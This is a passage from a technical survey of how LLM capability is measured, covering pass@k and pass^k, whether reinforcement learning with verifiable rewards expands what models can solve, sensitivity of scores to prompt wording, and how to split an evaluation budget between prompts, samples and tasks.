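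Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves a general version of this trade-off. If each method solves some tasks that no other method solves, any shift between methods that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some task. If the success rate also falls on the tasks that were hardest for the base model, the base model must eventually overtake the trained one. Liu infers that reinforcement learning cannot expand what a model can solve, but the proof assumes a fixed list of methods and so rules out new ones from the start. The proof also doesn't apply if one method is at least as good as the others on every task, because shifting to that method makes no task harder.

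### Counting tasks above a stated rate

Cover@τ, the share of tasks with a success rate of at least τ, separates the two readings. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weight

k(1 − τ)^(k − 1)

Every threshold τ has the same weight at k = 1, but at k = 256 half of the weight lies below τ = 0.0027 and 95% lies below 0.012. A comparison at pass@256 therefore depends almost entirely on how many tasks have success rates above thresholds of about 1% or less.

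Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five algorithms and tested it on five kinds of mathematics problems that differed from the training problems. The algorithms included GRPO, which is widely used, and KL-Cov, a variant meant to keep the outputs varied.

| | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

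The share of tasks with a success rate of one half or more must lie between the values in the last two columns. This share is at least 23.3% for KL-Cov and at most 14.9% for the base model, so KL-Cov is ahead on "most samples". GRPO probably leads the base model as well, but their ranges overlap. On probability problems unlike those in training, the base model did well only at thresholds below about 0.01, and its share had dropped sharply by 0.025. On a set of integration problems, training with one of the five algorithms left the model worse than its base at both thresholds.

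A trained model can also score higher by finishing sooner, because evaluators limit the number of tokens per answer and count any answer that exceeds the limit as wrong. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with their base models, which already reasoned at length. It split each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the limit, being right once finished, and solving problems that the base model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part subtracts problems that only the base model solved.

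With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, the base models often ran out before finishing, and finishing more often accounted for 82% of the change. Sixteen of the trained models had base models that nearly always finished within the limit used in training, and all sixteen were right more often on the physics problems they finished. Newly solved problems never added more than 2.1 points. The test should have made new capabilities easy to find, because eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 0.2 success rate on a problem has a 17% chance of failing all eight times. When Shan Yang drew more samples or read the solutions for 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up as new capabilities.

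### Testing the crossings

Pass@k curves can cross by chance, and the estimates at k = 50 and k = 51 come from nearly the same data, so a long stretch in which one curve is lower may reflect bad luck on a few problems. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, counted a crossing only if the trained model was significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one, after correcting for testing many values of k. Of nine public models tested at ordinary token limits, one narrowly met this standard, and none did after a further correction for testing nine models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models.

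The token limit alone could change the result. On the same 1,000 problems, the model DeepScaleR showed no crossing at a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a significant one at 32,000. The 8,000-token limit cut short 30.6% of the base model's answers and 12.2% of DeepScaleR's.

The clearest test used 1,060 new competition problems, 128 samples per problem and the highest limit. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base models at some k between about 11 and 63. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no significant loss. In separate training runs from another small model, all four trained versions fell behind that model at around k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096.

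One of the two models that fell behind was ProRL, which its developers trained for much longer than usual in 2025. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports their claim that long training lets a model solve some problems that the base model misses even with extensive sampling. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL's gains came on some hard coding tasks and some tasks unlike its training data, while its performance on other tasks plateaued. Chen Yang's result is for competition mathematics, so that result and the developers' claim could both be right.

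ProRL's losses were concentrated in a few problems. The base model solved each of two AIME24 problems on 14 of 128 samples. ProRL solved one of them on 105 samples and the other on none. Across the models that Chen Yang studied, training improved accuracy on hard problems on average, but 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could sometimes solve dropped to no successes. Those problems account for the whole loss at large k. On them, the trained models usually repeated one wrong answer.

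### Requiring correct reasoning

A model can reach a right answer by faulty reasoning, and a large k gives it many chances to do so. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, a version of pass@k that counts a sample as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

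In one comparison, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with a version trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary pass@k. The trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every k up to 1,024 on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Its advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets, and it had no advantage on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewards for answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions are sound, and sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time while unsound ones do so 20% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is 0.41. Sound solutions score 0.49 above it on average and unsound ones 0.21 below it, so training makes sound solutions more common. This argument requires that the model already produce some sound solutions. It supports a claim about how often the model reasons well and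 is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view that the base model already had the solutions.

Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand. Among the hardest school arithmetic problems that their base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one correct solution with correct reasoning. On hard AIME24 problems, the figure was 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case, so these rare successes were mostly not luck. The AIME24 check used a model with 7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion, and Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge the reasoning. If that judge wrongly rejects sound solutions, it lowers the score most for a model with only one or two successes per problem, which is usually the base model. They ran the judge several times on each solution, and the trained model still scored well when a solution counted only if every run accepted it. But repeated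 runs don't remove an error that the judge makes every time.

### When a rare success counts

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) divides tasks into three regions by success rate. The null set contains tasks on which a model fails all 128 attempts, which implies a success rate below about 0.023. The feasible set contains tasks with a success rate of at least 0.125, or one success in eight samples on average. Tasks between the two are transitional.

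The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the tasks in the base models' null set, 22.6% moved to the feasible set, with a mean success rate of about 0.60. A change that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the Llama and Gemma models also got worse at single operations they had previously done well.

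Wang and colleagues explain the gains by how success rates multiply across steps. A model that gets each operation right 30% of the time gets five in a row right with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If training raises the rate to 70%, that probability rises to about 0.17. They call this a new capability, although the model has only become better at steps it could already take.

Whether a capability counts as new depends on k, the number of samples drawn per task. If a model's success rate on a task before training is 0.0024, it has a 73% chance of failing all 128 samples, so the task would probably be in the null set. With 1,000 samples, the same model has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. The same training therefore counts as adding a capability if k is 128 and as making an existing one more reliable if k is 1,000.

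*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an agent's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once under unlimited resampling, given a fixed number of steps to interact with its environment. Plain sampling gives every text a nonzero probability, so the base agent's boundary already includes every problem that can be solved within those steps, and training can't add any. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work using this kind of measure as showing that training can take agents past the base model's boundary. Under plain sampling, such a result can hold only for a limited number of samples.

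On the "most samples" reading, the two sides largely agree. Yue and colleagues find that more problems have success rates near 1 after training, and they describe the benefit as more efficient sampling. The replies add evidence that this gain extends to new kinds of problems, with some losses.

On the "some sample" reading, with k fixed at a few hundred, the evidence is still mixed. Small models often solve fewer problems in total after training, but that isn't true of every model. Even when the total falls, the trained model may solve some problems that the base model can't. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times.

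Some of those new successes could be due to resampling, however. If the base model solves a problem with probability 0.003 per sample, it has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 54% chance of at least one success in the next 256 samples without any training. To separate the effect of training from that of resampling, an evaluator has to rerun the base model on the problems it failed.

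The harder disagreement is over whether training can produce solutions the base model would practically never find. To show with 95% confidence that a base model's success rate on a problem is below 0.0001, an evaluator needs about 30,000 failures in a row, which is several times more samples per problem than any of these experiments drew.

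## Scores from many prompts

Pass@k and pass^k use one prompt for each task. Most benchmarks also use one template for all tasks of the same kind, so the score measures how often a model succeeds with that template. This score is no higher than the best template's and no lower than the worst's. If the template were drawn at random, the score would also be a rough estimate of the average over templates, but benchmark writers usually pick a wording they expect to work.

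Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, measured how much depends on that choice. They tested 20 models on 39 kinds of task from three benchmarks. For 25 of the kinds, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the templates and people removed the faulty ones, which left about 4,400. The researchers tried each template on 100 tasks and collected about 6.5 million outputs in all, one per prompt. (They call a kind of task a "task" and a single problem a "sample".)

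Small changes in wording had large effects. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in instructions to write a word without a certain letter lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. For 15 of the 25 kinds of task, two valid templates produced rankings of the models that disagreed more often than they agreed. On one kind, T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one template and ninth with another.

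In a smaller test of four OpenAI models, the benchmark's own templates scored above the estimated average over rewordings in 72.5% of cases, but they scored below the best rewordings. With a well-chosen template, text-davinci-002 got more than 90% right on eight of ten kinds of task.

### Best, average and combined scores

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the choice of score should depend on its purpose. Let ε(i) be the share of tasks that a model gets right with template i. They define four scores:

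MaxP = the highest ε(i) over all templates

AvgP = the mean of ε(i) over all templates

Sat = 1 − (MaxP − AvgP)

CPS = Sat × MaxP

MaxP, the best-prompt score, is for a developer building one application, who can choose a template and insert every user's input into it. AvgP, the multi-prompt average, is for companies reporting on a new model. Saturation (Sat) measures how little the model's score drops when the template is not the best one. The combined performance score (CPS) is for someone choosing a model for a platform with many uses, such as a general chatbot.

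On one rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first with a MaxP of 0.74, but their AvgP was only 0.17 and 0.15. Falcon's MaxP supports the claim that some template, reused for all tasks of this kind, gives a right answer 74% of the time on a single attempt. By the bound on averages given earlier, that template usually works on at least 48% of the tasks. Falcon's AvgP supports the claim that a randomly drawn template and task give a right answer 17% of the time, so at most 34% of the prompts usually work. These figures ignore sampling error. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overestimates MaxP, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the chosen template on new tasks.

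The combined score is harder to interpret. The first row below uses Falcon's results, and the others are invented.

| | MaxP | AvgP | Sat | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Instruct-7B | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Same average, weaker best template | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Same score with every template | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Fails with every template | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

A model that always fails has perfect saturation, so saturation means little on its own. The second row has a higher CPS than Falcon, although its best template scores lower and its average is the same. Finding one better template among hundreds barely changes the average, so it lowers saturation and can lower a model's CPS.

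A high CPS guarantees that both MaxP and AvgP are high. MaxP can't be lower than CPS, because saturation is at most 1. Rearranging the definition gives AvgP = CPS/MaxP + MaxP − 1, which is at least 2√CPS − 1. A CPS of 0.81 therefore guarantees an average of at least 0.8, while a CPS of 0.32 guarantees only 0.13.

### Worst wordings and spreads

A company that can't control how its customers write may care most about the worst wording. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) took requests from an existing benchmark, had GPT-4 reword each one ten times and corrected the rewordings by hand. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with its own answers and estimated the chance that the model's answer was better. For each request, the researchers recorded the lowest, highest and mean result over the eleven wordings, then averaged each figure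 over all requests.

Llama-2-70B-chat scored 32.2 with the original wordings, on a scale where 50 means parity with GPT-4 Turbo. Its mean score over all wordings was 29.2, its worst-prompt score was 9.4 and its best-prompt score was 54.9. The bad wordings were hard to predict. The three Llama models had the same worst wording on only about 2% of requests, and all seven models in the study almost never agreed on one.

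A worst-prompt score supports an "all prompts" claim, but only for the wordings in the set. If each answer is graded pass or fail, the score is the share of tasks that the model gets right under every wording.

A year earlier, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the words fixed and varied only the format, such as capital letters, colons, spacing and the numbering of options. They define the spread as the best format's score minus the worst format's score. Over 53 kinds of task, with ten random formats each, the median spread was 7.5 points, and LLaMA-2-13B had a spread of 76 points on one kind. When LLaMA-2-13B and the larger LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would reverse their order by at least two points.

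The spread between a model's best and worst scores across prompt formats supports two "some prompt" claims, that the model does well with at least one format and that it does badly with at least one. It does not show how well the model does with most formats. Adding formats can widen the spread but cannot shrink it, so a spread over ten formats is not comparable with one over 300.

### One template for all tasks or one for each

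Sclar and colleagues average over tasks and then look for the best and worst formats. Cao and colleagues look for the best and worst wordings of each request and then average. These orders can give very different results. Suppose that an evaluator has two templates and two tasks, and each template works on a different task:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Template's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | ✓ | ✗ | 0.5 |
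| Template B | ✗ | ✓ | 0.5 |

The best single template scores 0.5. Choosing the best template for each task scores 1.0, and choosing the worst for each task scores 0.

The best single template can never score higher than the best choice for each task. Let s(i, j) be the success rate of template i on task j. On any task, template i does no better than the best template for that task:

s(i, j) ≤ maxₕ s(h, j)

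where the maximum is over all templates h. Averaging both sides over tasks gives template i's score on the left and the score for choosing task by task on the right. Since this is true of every template, it is true of the one with the highest score. The two scores are equal only if some template is at least as good as all the others on every task. The same argument works in reverse for the lowest scores, which gives a complete ordering:

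worst for each task ≤ worst template ≤ average ≤ best template ≤ best for each task

With m templates, choosing the best template for each task scores at most m times as much as using the best single template for all tasks, because the highest of several success rates can't exceed their sum. The scores in the table above reach this limit.

The best-template score supports the claim that a single template works on a certain share of tasks. The score from choosing a template for each task supports only the claim that a certain share of tasks have some template that works. The best-template score is the relevant one for a developer who has to fix one template in advance. Someone who can check the answers can try one template after another and get the higher per-task score, but needs more attempts.

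In *Same Question, Different Answers*, a separate study from their work on repeated samples, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call the share of questions that a model gets right under at least one tested wording its "maximum capability", and the share it gets right under all of them its "reliable capability". "Maximum" is misleading, because another wording or another sample might succeed where all of these failed. "Maximum capability" is therefore a minimum for what the model could do with a wider choice of wordings.

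Hua and colleagues' results show how much the order can matter. When a language model judged the answers, Gemma-2's standard deviation on ARC-Challenge was so small that its scores with the best and worst templates can have differed by at most 2.4 points. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17, which is impossible with that standard deviation and may be a misprint for 0.017.) But when people marked the answers, correctness varied with the template on 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions, so choosing the best and worst template for each question would give scores 14 points apart.

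### Which prompts to average over

Like a claim about "most prompts", an average depends on how many copies of a wording the set contains, though the best and worst scores don't. An average therefore needs weights:

Σ wᵢ ε(i)

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. AvgP gives every template the same weight, which still leaves open how many templates of each type are in the set. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the templates for Mizrahi and colleagues by three methods. One of them, in which the model first describes the task and then writes instructions for it, produced 56% of the valid templates in one benchmark and 29% in another. If a model scored 0.9 on templates from that method and 0.5 on all others, its AvgP would be 0.73 with the first mix and 0.61 with the second. These weights came from how many usable templates each method happened to produce.

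The average also depends on which wordings researchers keep. To build *Evalita-LLM*, a benchmark of Italian tasks, Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues (2025) tried candidate prompts on a group of development models and discarded any that none of the models understood. This probably removes many bad prompts, but it also raises the average for similar models, because prompts are removed when models fail on them. The bias should be smaller for a model that wasn't used in the selection.

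An average over real users' prompts would naturally weight each wording by how often people use it. Cao and colleagues argue that a set of templates can't represent real use, because users rarely separate a general instruction from the particular case and often have only one or two requests. But GPT-4 wrote their rewordings, so their scores don't reflect how often users choose each wording either. Faghih and colleagues, who also used machine-written rewordings, say that the variation they found is a lower bound on what real users would see. If users' wordings include the ones tested, that is right for the gap between the best and worst wording of each question. Adding wordings can't narrow that gap, but it could raise or lower the average.

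Optimising the prompt for each model puts all the weight on one template. This avoids the unfairness of a shared template that happens to suit one model, a real concern because Sclar and colleagues found that the formats that suit different models are only weakly correlated. But the score depends on how hard the evaluator searched. To save money on the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues tried all their templates on ten tasks, the best 100 on ten more, and the best ten on the rest. Such a search can easily discard the true best template in the first round. The score is also a poor guide to how well a model works for users who write their own prompts, and the search has to exclude templates that give away the answers.

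### Capability as an average

Some researchers build an average over prompts into the definition of capability. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) do so in a paper on their Master Key Hypothesis, the idea that a capability corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activations that researchers can transfer to another model. They say that a capability is present in a model M if

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

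where m is a measure of performance, E is the average over queries q and prompts p drawn from stated distributions, and τ is a baseline. Performance must also survive minor changes in wording. Like Jaster's account of human ability, this uses a single proportion. Each model may have its own distribution of prompts, and the definition doesn't specify how to choose it.

The choice of prompts can settle whether a model counts as having a capability. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model gemma-2-9B got 3.0% right when the prompt asked only for the answer and 66.6% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. If having the capability means reaching a baseline of 30% on average, the model has it only if at least 43% of the prompts ask for reasoning. Requiring robustness to minor changes in the prompt doesn't help much, because it is unclear whether adding "Let's think step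 by step" is a minor change.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also distinguish latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model would need training to acquire. Steering means adding a vector to the model's internal activations as it runs. A vector derived from the smaller gemma-2-2B raised gemma-2-9B's accuracy on the answer-only prompt from 3.0% to 60.1%. Gemma-2-2B itself gained little, going from 5.8% to 13.3% with a step-by-step prompt and to 9.5% with steering.

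So a capability that fails the definition of "present" isn't necessarily absent. A model can average below the baseline and still do very well with one prompt, as model A does in the section on readings, and then the capability is latent. To show that a capability is absent, an evaluator would have to rule out every suitable vector as well as every suitable prompt. In another experiment, steering raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on a set of mathematics questions from 61.1% to 71.3%, even though the model already had a step-by-step prompt. Balasubramanian and colleagues say they left the definitions vague on purpose, and after seeing their results they call the definitions incomplete.

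### How much wording matters in newer models

Studies of models from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that changing the prompt shifts overall scores by less than the tens of points that some older models gained or lost. *Same Question, Different Answers* covers 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy over the reworded questions was usually within five points of accuracy on the original wordings. On GSM8K, however, accuracy fell for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points.

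Faulty rewordings could explain much of that drop. People who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed with the study's automatic filters on 92% to 98% of them, so a few percent of the rewordings may have asked a different question, which in arithmetic usually has a different answer. A few faulty rewordings would rarely change the most common result over all wordings, and using that result removed most of the drop for most models. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

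Two other studies also found modest effects. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models under three prompts of increasing detail. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Even so, about one in six pairs of models changed order between two prompts. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five leading models gave consistent judgments on reworded moral questions at rates of 0.90 to 1.00, higher than predicted.

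Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on five rewordings of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable, but accuracy fell significantly. The researchers took each model's most probable next token as its answer, which may have misjudged some models. The bottom six had nearly identical scores on all six benchmarks, between 0.22 and 0.27, as they would by almost always choosing the same option.

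Hua and colleagues blame scoring of this sort for much of the apparent sensitivity. Using a language model as the judge reduced the variation in accuracy and made rankings more stable across templates. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings rose from 0.30 to 0.92, but on GPQA-Diamond it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. A judge isn't always necessary. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's (0.96 in both cases).

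When a language model judges the answers, its rankings can also depend on the wording of the judging prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test in which one model judged the answers of four others under five wordings of the judging instructions. On SQuAD v2, a set of reading questions, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.18 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). On MT-Bench, which has open-ended conversations, the rankings never changed. Each comparison used only 100 answers per kind of task, so models of similar quality could easily swap places. Hua and colleagues kept the judging prompt fixed while they changed the templates, so this test doesn't refute their findings, but the accuracy they report for each model could depend on how they worded the judging prompt.

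Some tasks can be scored without a judge or a program that searches the text for an answer. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026), researchers had models turn written theories into programs, ran the programs and compared their numerical results. They accept that scoring can exaggerate sensitivity, but cite a 2026 finding that word choice alone measurably changes output quality. Their own comparison can't rule out such an effect, because its two formats use different words around the same statements.

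Better scoring does not remove the changes on individual questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before each question. They sampled 20 answers without the extra text and two with each of ten texts, then subtracted the average change that resampling alone would produce.

| | Change in accuracy on GPQA | Average change per question, up or down | Average drop on the worst-affected tenth |
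|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

All figures are in percentage points. For the first three models, gains on some questions nearly cancelled losses on others. The affected questions differed from model to model, so an evaluator couldn't identify them by testing another model. The models in the table ran without extended reasoning, and GPT-5.4 became more stable when allowed to reason longer.

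The middle column probably understates how much a particular text matters. Zhang and colleagues averaged each question's results over the ten texts before measuring the change. If five texts raised a question's success rate by 20 points and the other five lowered it by 20, the question would count as perfectly stable. Measuring the size of the change for each text before averaging would give 20 points, but with only two answers per text, most of the measured change could be noise.

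## Varying prompts and samples together

The pass@k formulas assume that every sample on a task uses the same prompt. If an evaluator has several prompts for the task, "pass@10" can mean at least three different things, and one version of the score can be nine times another for the same model.

In the section on readings, model A has one prompt with a success rate of 0.9 and nine that never work, while all ten of model B's prompts have a success rate of 0.09. An evaluator drawing ten samples could pick one prompt at random and use it for all ten. She could also pick a prompt at random before each sample, in which case some prompts may repeat and others may not be used, or she could use each prompt once.

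| pass@10 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One random prompt, kept for all ten samples | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| A fresh random prompt for each sample | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Each prompt used once | 0.90 | 0.61 |

If she keeps one prompt for all ten samples, there is a one in ten chance that it is model A's good prompt, in which case at least one sample almost certainly succeeds. If she draws a new prompt at random for each sample, each sample succeeds with probability 0.09, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 0.61. If she uses each prompt once, the good prompt gets one sample, which succeeds with probability 0.9. Model B's prompts are all equally good, so the choice makes no difference.

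For pass^3, the ranking is reversed. With the same prompt for all three samples, model A scores 0.1 × 0.9³, or 0.073. With fresh draws it scores 0.09³, or 0.0007, and with three different prompts it scores zero, because at least two of them never work. Model B scores 0.0007 in all three cases.

Keeping the same prompt for every sample corresponds to a user who retries without rewording. Drawing a new prompt for each sample corresponds to ten users who each word the request in their own way. Using each prompt once gives the chance that a round, as defined in the section on readings, contains a success. None of the three describes someone who already knows model A's good prompt. That person should keep using it and would have a pass@10 of practically 1.

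### Why keeping the prompt changes the score

Let p be the success rate of a randomly chosen prompt for one task, and let a be the mean of p over the prompts. With a kept prompt, the scores are

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ]

pass^k = E[pᵏ]

where E is the average over prompts. With fresh draws, every sample succeeds with probability a, so the scores are 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ and aᵏ.

Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. (A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph.) For success rates between 0 and 1, both pᵏ and (1 − p)ᵏ are convex, so

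E[(1 − p)ᵏ] ≥ (1 − a)ᵏ

E[pᵏ] ≥ aᵏ

Using the same prompt for all k samples, instead of drawing a new one each time, lowers pass@k and raises pass^k, unless k is 1 or all the prompts have the same success rate. After a failure, the prompt is more likely to be a bad one, so another sample on it is less likely to succeed than a sample on a new prompt. After a success, another sample on the same prompt is more likely to succeed than one on a new prompt.

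For k = 2, E[p²] equals a² plus the variance of p across prompts, so using the same prompt for both samples raises pass^2 by that variance and lowers pass@2 by the same amount. For model A, the variance is 0.073.

Using each prompt once has the opposite effect to using one prompt for every sample. The probability that all k samples fail is the product of the prompts' failure rates, which is never larger than the kth power of their mean. So pass@k is at least as high as with fresh draws. The same inequality applies to success rates, so pass^k is no higher. Both results also hold when there are more prompts than samples, if the evaluator picks prompts at random without repeats.

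### Runs that share a hidden condition

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the same two inequalities for any hidden condition that affects a whole set of runs, such as a shared prompt template, the state of a cache or the difficulty of the task. The paper models an agent's run as a Markov chain. The run moves between states such as planning or calling a tool, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, until it ends in success or failure.

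The paper suggests testing for hidden correlation by comparing the measured pass^k with Rᵏ, where R is the overall probability that a run succeeds. A large gap suggests that the runs have something in common, but doesn't identify it. GPT-4o's pass^8 on τ-bench was far higher than its mean success rate would predict if all tasks were equally hard, but differences between the tasks could explain that even if wording had no effect. To isolate the effect of wording, an evaluator would have to compare runs that reuse one prompt with runs that each use a fresh prompt for the same task. The paper checks its inequalities only on simulated runs, so it doesn't show how large the gap is for real agents.

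Greedy decoding is the extreme case. If a model always gives the same output to the same prompt, each prompt's success rate is either 0 or 1, so retrying the same prompt doesn't help, but rewording it can. If 30% of wordings work, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten wordings chosen at random will work.

With ordinary sampling the gain from rewording is smaller, but *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) found one on the HumanEval programming problems. Compared with repeated sampling of the original wording, the best of three rewording methods, with ten solutions per problem, gave relative gains in pass@10 of 6.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In a simpler version, a translator turned the question into Chinese and back before each run, which raised GPT-4o-mini's pass@10 by 5.7%.

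These results fit Jensen's inequality but don't test it directly. The kept prompt was the original wording, not a randomly chosen one, so some of the gain could have come from rewordings that were clearer than the original. Reporting only the best of three methods also makes the gain look somewhat larger than it is.

### How to spend 100 runs on an average

An evaluator who wants the mean success rate over many possible wordings has to decide how many prompts to use and how often to run each. Suppose she draws M prompts at random and takes K samples on each. Let v be the variance of the success rate between prompts, and let w be the average variance between samples on the same prompt, which is the mean of p(1 − p). The variance of her estimate is

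v/M + w/(MK)

and its square root is the standard error, a measure of how far the estimate typically falls from the true mean.

Suppose she can afford 100 runs, the standard deviation between prompts is 0.15 (so v is 0.0225), and w is 0.2.

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.157 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.065 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.047 |

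With 100 runs in total, the second term of the formula is always 0.2/100, so only the number of prompts matters. Running one prompt a million times would still leave a standard error of 0.15.

This assumes that writing and checking a new prompt takes no resources. If it takes as many resources as c runs, the best number of samples per prompt is about √(cw/v). In this example, that number is 3 when c = 1 and 9 when c = 9.

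The formula also assumes that the claim is about wordings in general. If the claim is only about ten listed prompts, and she uses all of them equally, the differences between them add no error. With ten samples on each prompt, the standard error for the mean of the ten is then 0.045, compared with 0.065 when the same data are used for a claim about wordings in general.

Estimating v and w separately requires repeated samples on at least some prompts. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the request and 100 samples per version. It measured the originality of the ideas and the number of ideas in each answer, called fluency.

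| Share of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Prompts suiting some models better than others | 12% | 11% |
| Resampling | 11% | 34% |

For a single model, the second and third rows together correspond to v and the last row to w. By the formula above, running one prompt 100 times instead of 100 prompts once each multiplies the standard error by nine for originality and by between five and six for fluency. So spreading the runs across prompts reduces the standard error even when the prompt matters less than resampling. But plain rewordings would probably differ less than these ten versions, which included a persona and a worked example.

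### Adding tasks

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive the same formula for tasks instead of prompts. Their framework has three levels: a scenario, such as a retailer with its tools and records; the tasks within it, called instances; and the runs of one instance, called samples. The variance of a scenario's mean pass rate is the variance between tasks divided by the number of tasks, plus the average variance between runs divided by the total number of runs.

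They illustrate it with 20 simulated tasks whose success rates are random numbers between 0 and 1, each run 20 times. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 0.025. The correct figure is 0.073, almost three times as large, because there are still only 20 tasks. As with the listed prompts, the larger figure applies to a claim about tasks of this kind in general. For a claim about those 20 tasks alone, only the variation between runs of the same task matters.

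The framework has no separate level for wording. An instance includes the system prompt and the user's intent, so if each task has one wording, any effect of that wording counts as part of the task's difficulty. If a simulated user rewords the request on each run, the effect counts as variation between runs.

Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting the mean pass rate, pass@k and pass^k together, with standard errors and enough per-task detail to reveal any tasks that got worse. They did this for Qwen-3.8-27b on Thinkingbox, before and after reinforcement learning. The mean pass rate rose in all five scenarios, by 4 to 15 percentage points, and the estimates of pass^k rose too. But pass@5 and pass@20 showed no significant change, so reporting only pass@20 would have hidden the improvement. In the banking scenario, which had the largest gain, the pass rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks, though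 some of those falls may be noise.

They leave the question of how to divide a budget to future work. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for tasks and repeated runs, again without a level for wording. Its method uses disagreement between runs of the same task to bound the error, so it can give a narrower confidence interval (a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability) when repeated runs mostly agree.

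Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, includes all three. Suppose an evaluator tries V templates on each of N tasks and runs every combination R times. For one model at one temperature, with no judge, Messing's formula for the variance of the mean score reduces to

σ²(task)/N + σ²(template)/V + σ²(task × template)/(NV) + σ²(run)/(NVR)

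The third term covers templates that suit some tasks better than others. Adding runs reduces only the last term, which also shrinks with more tasks or templates. With a single template, adding tasks doesn't change the second term.

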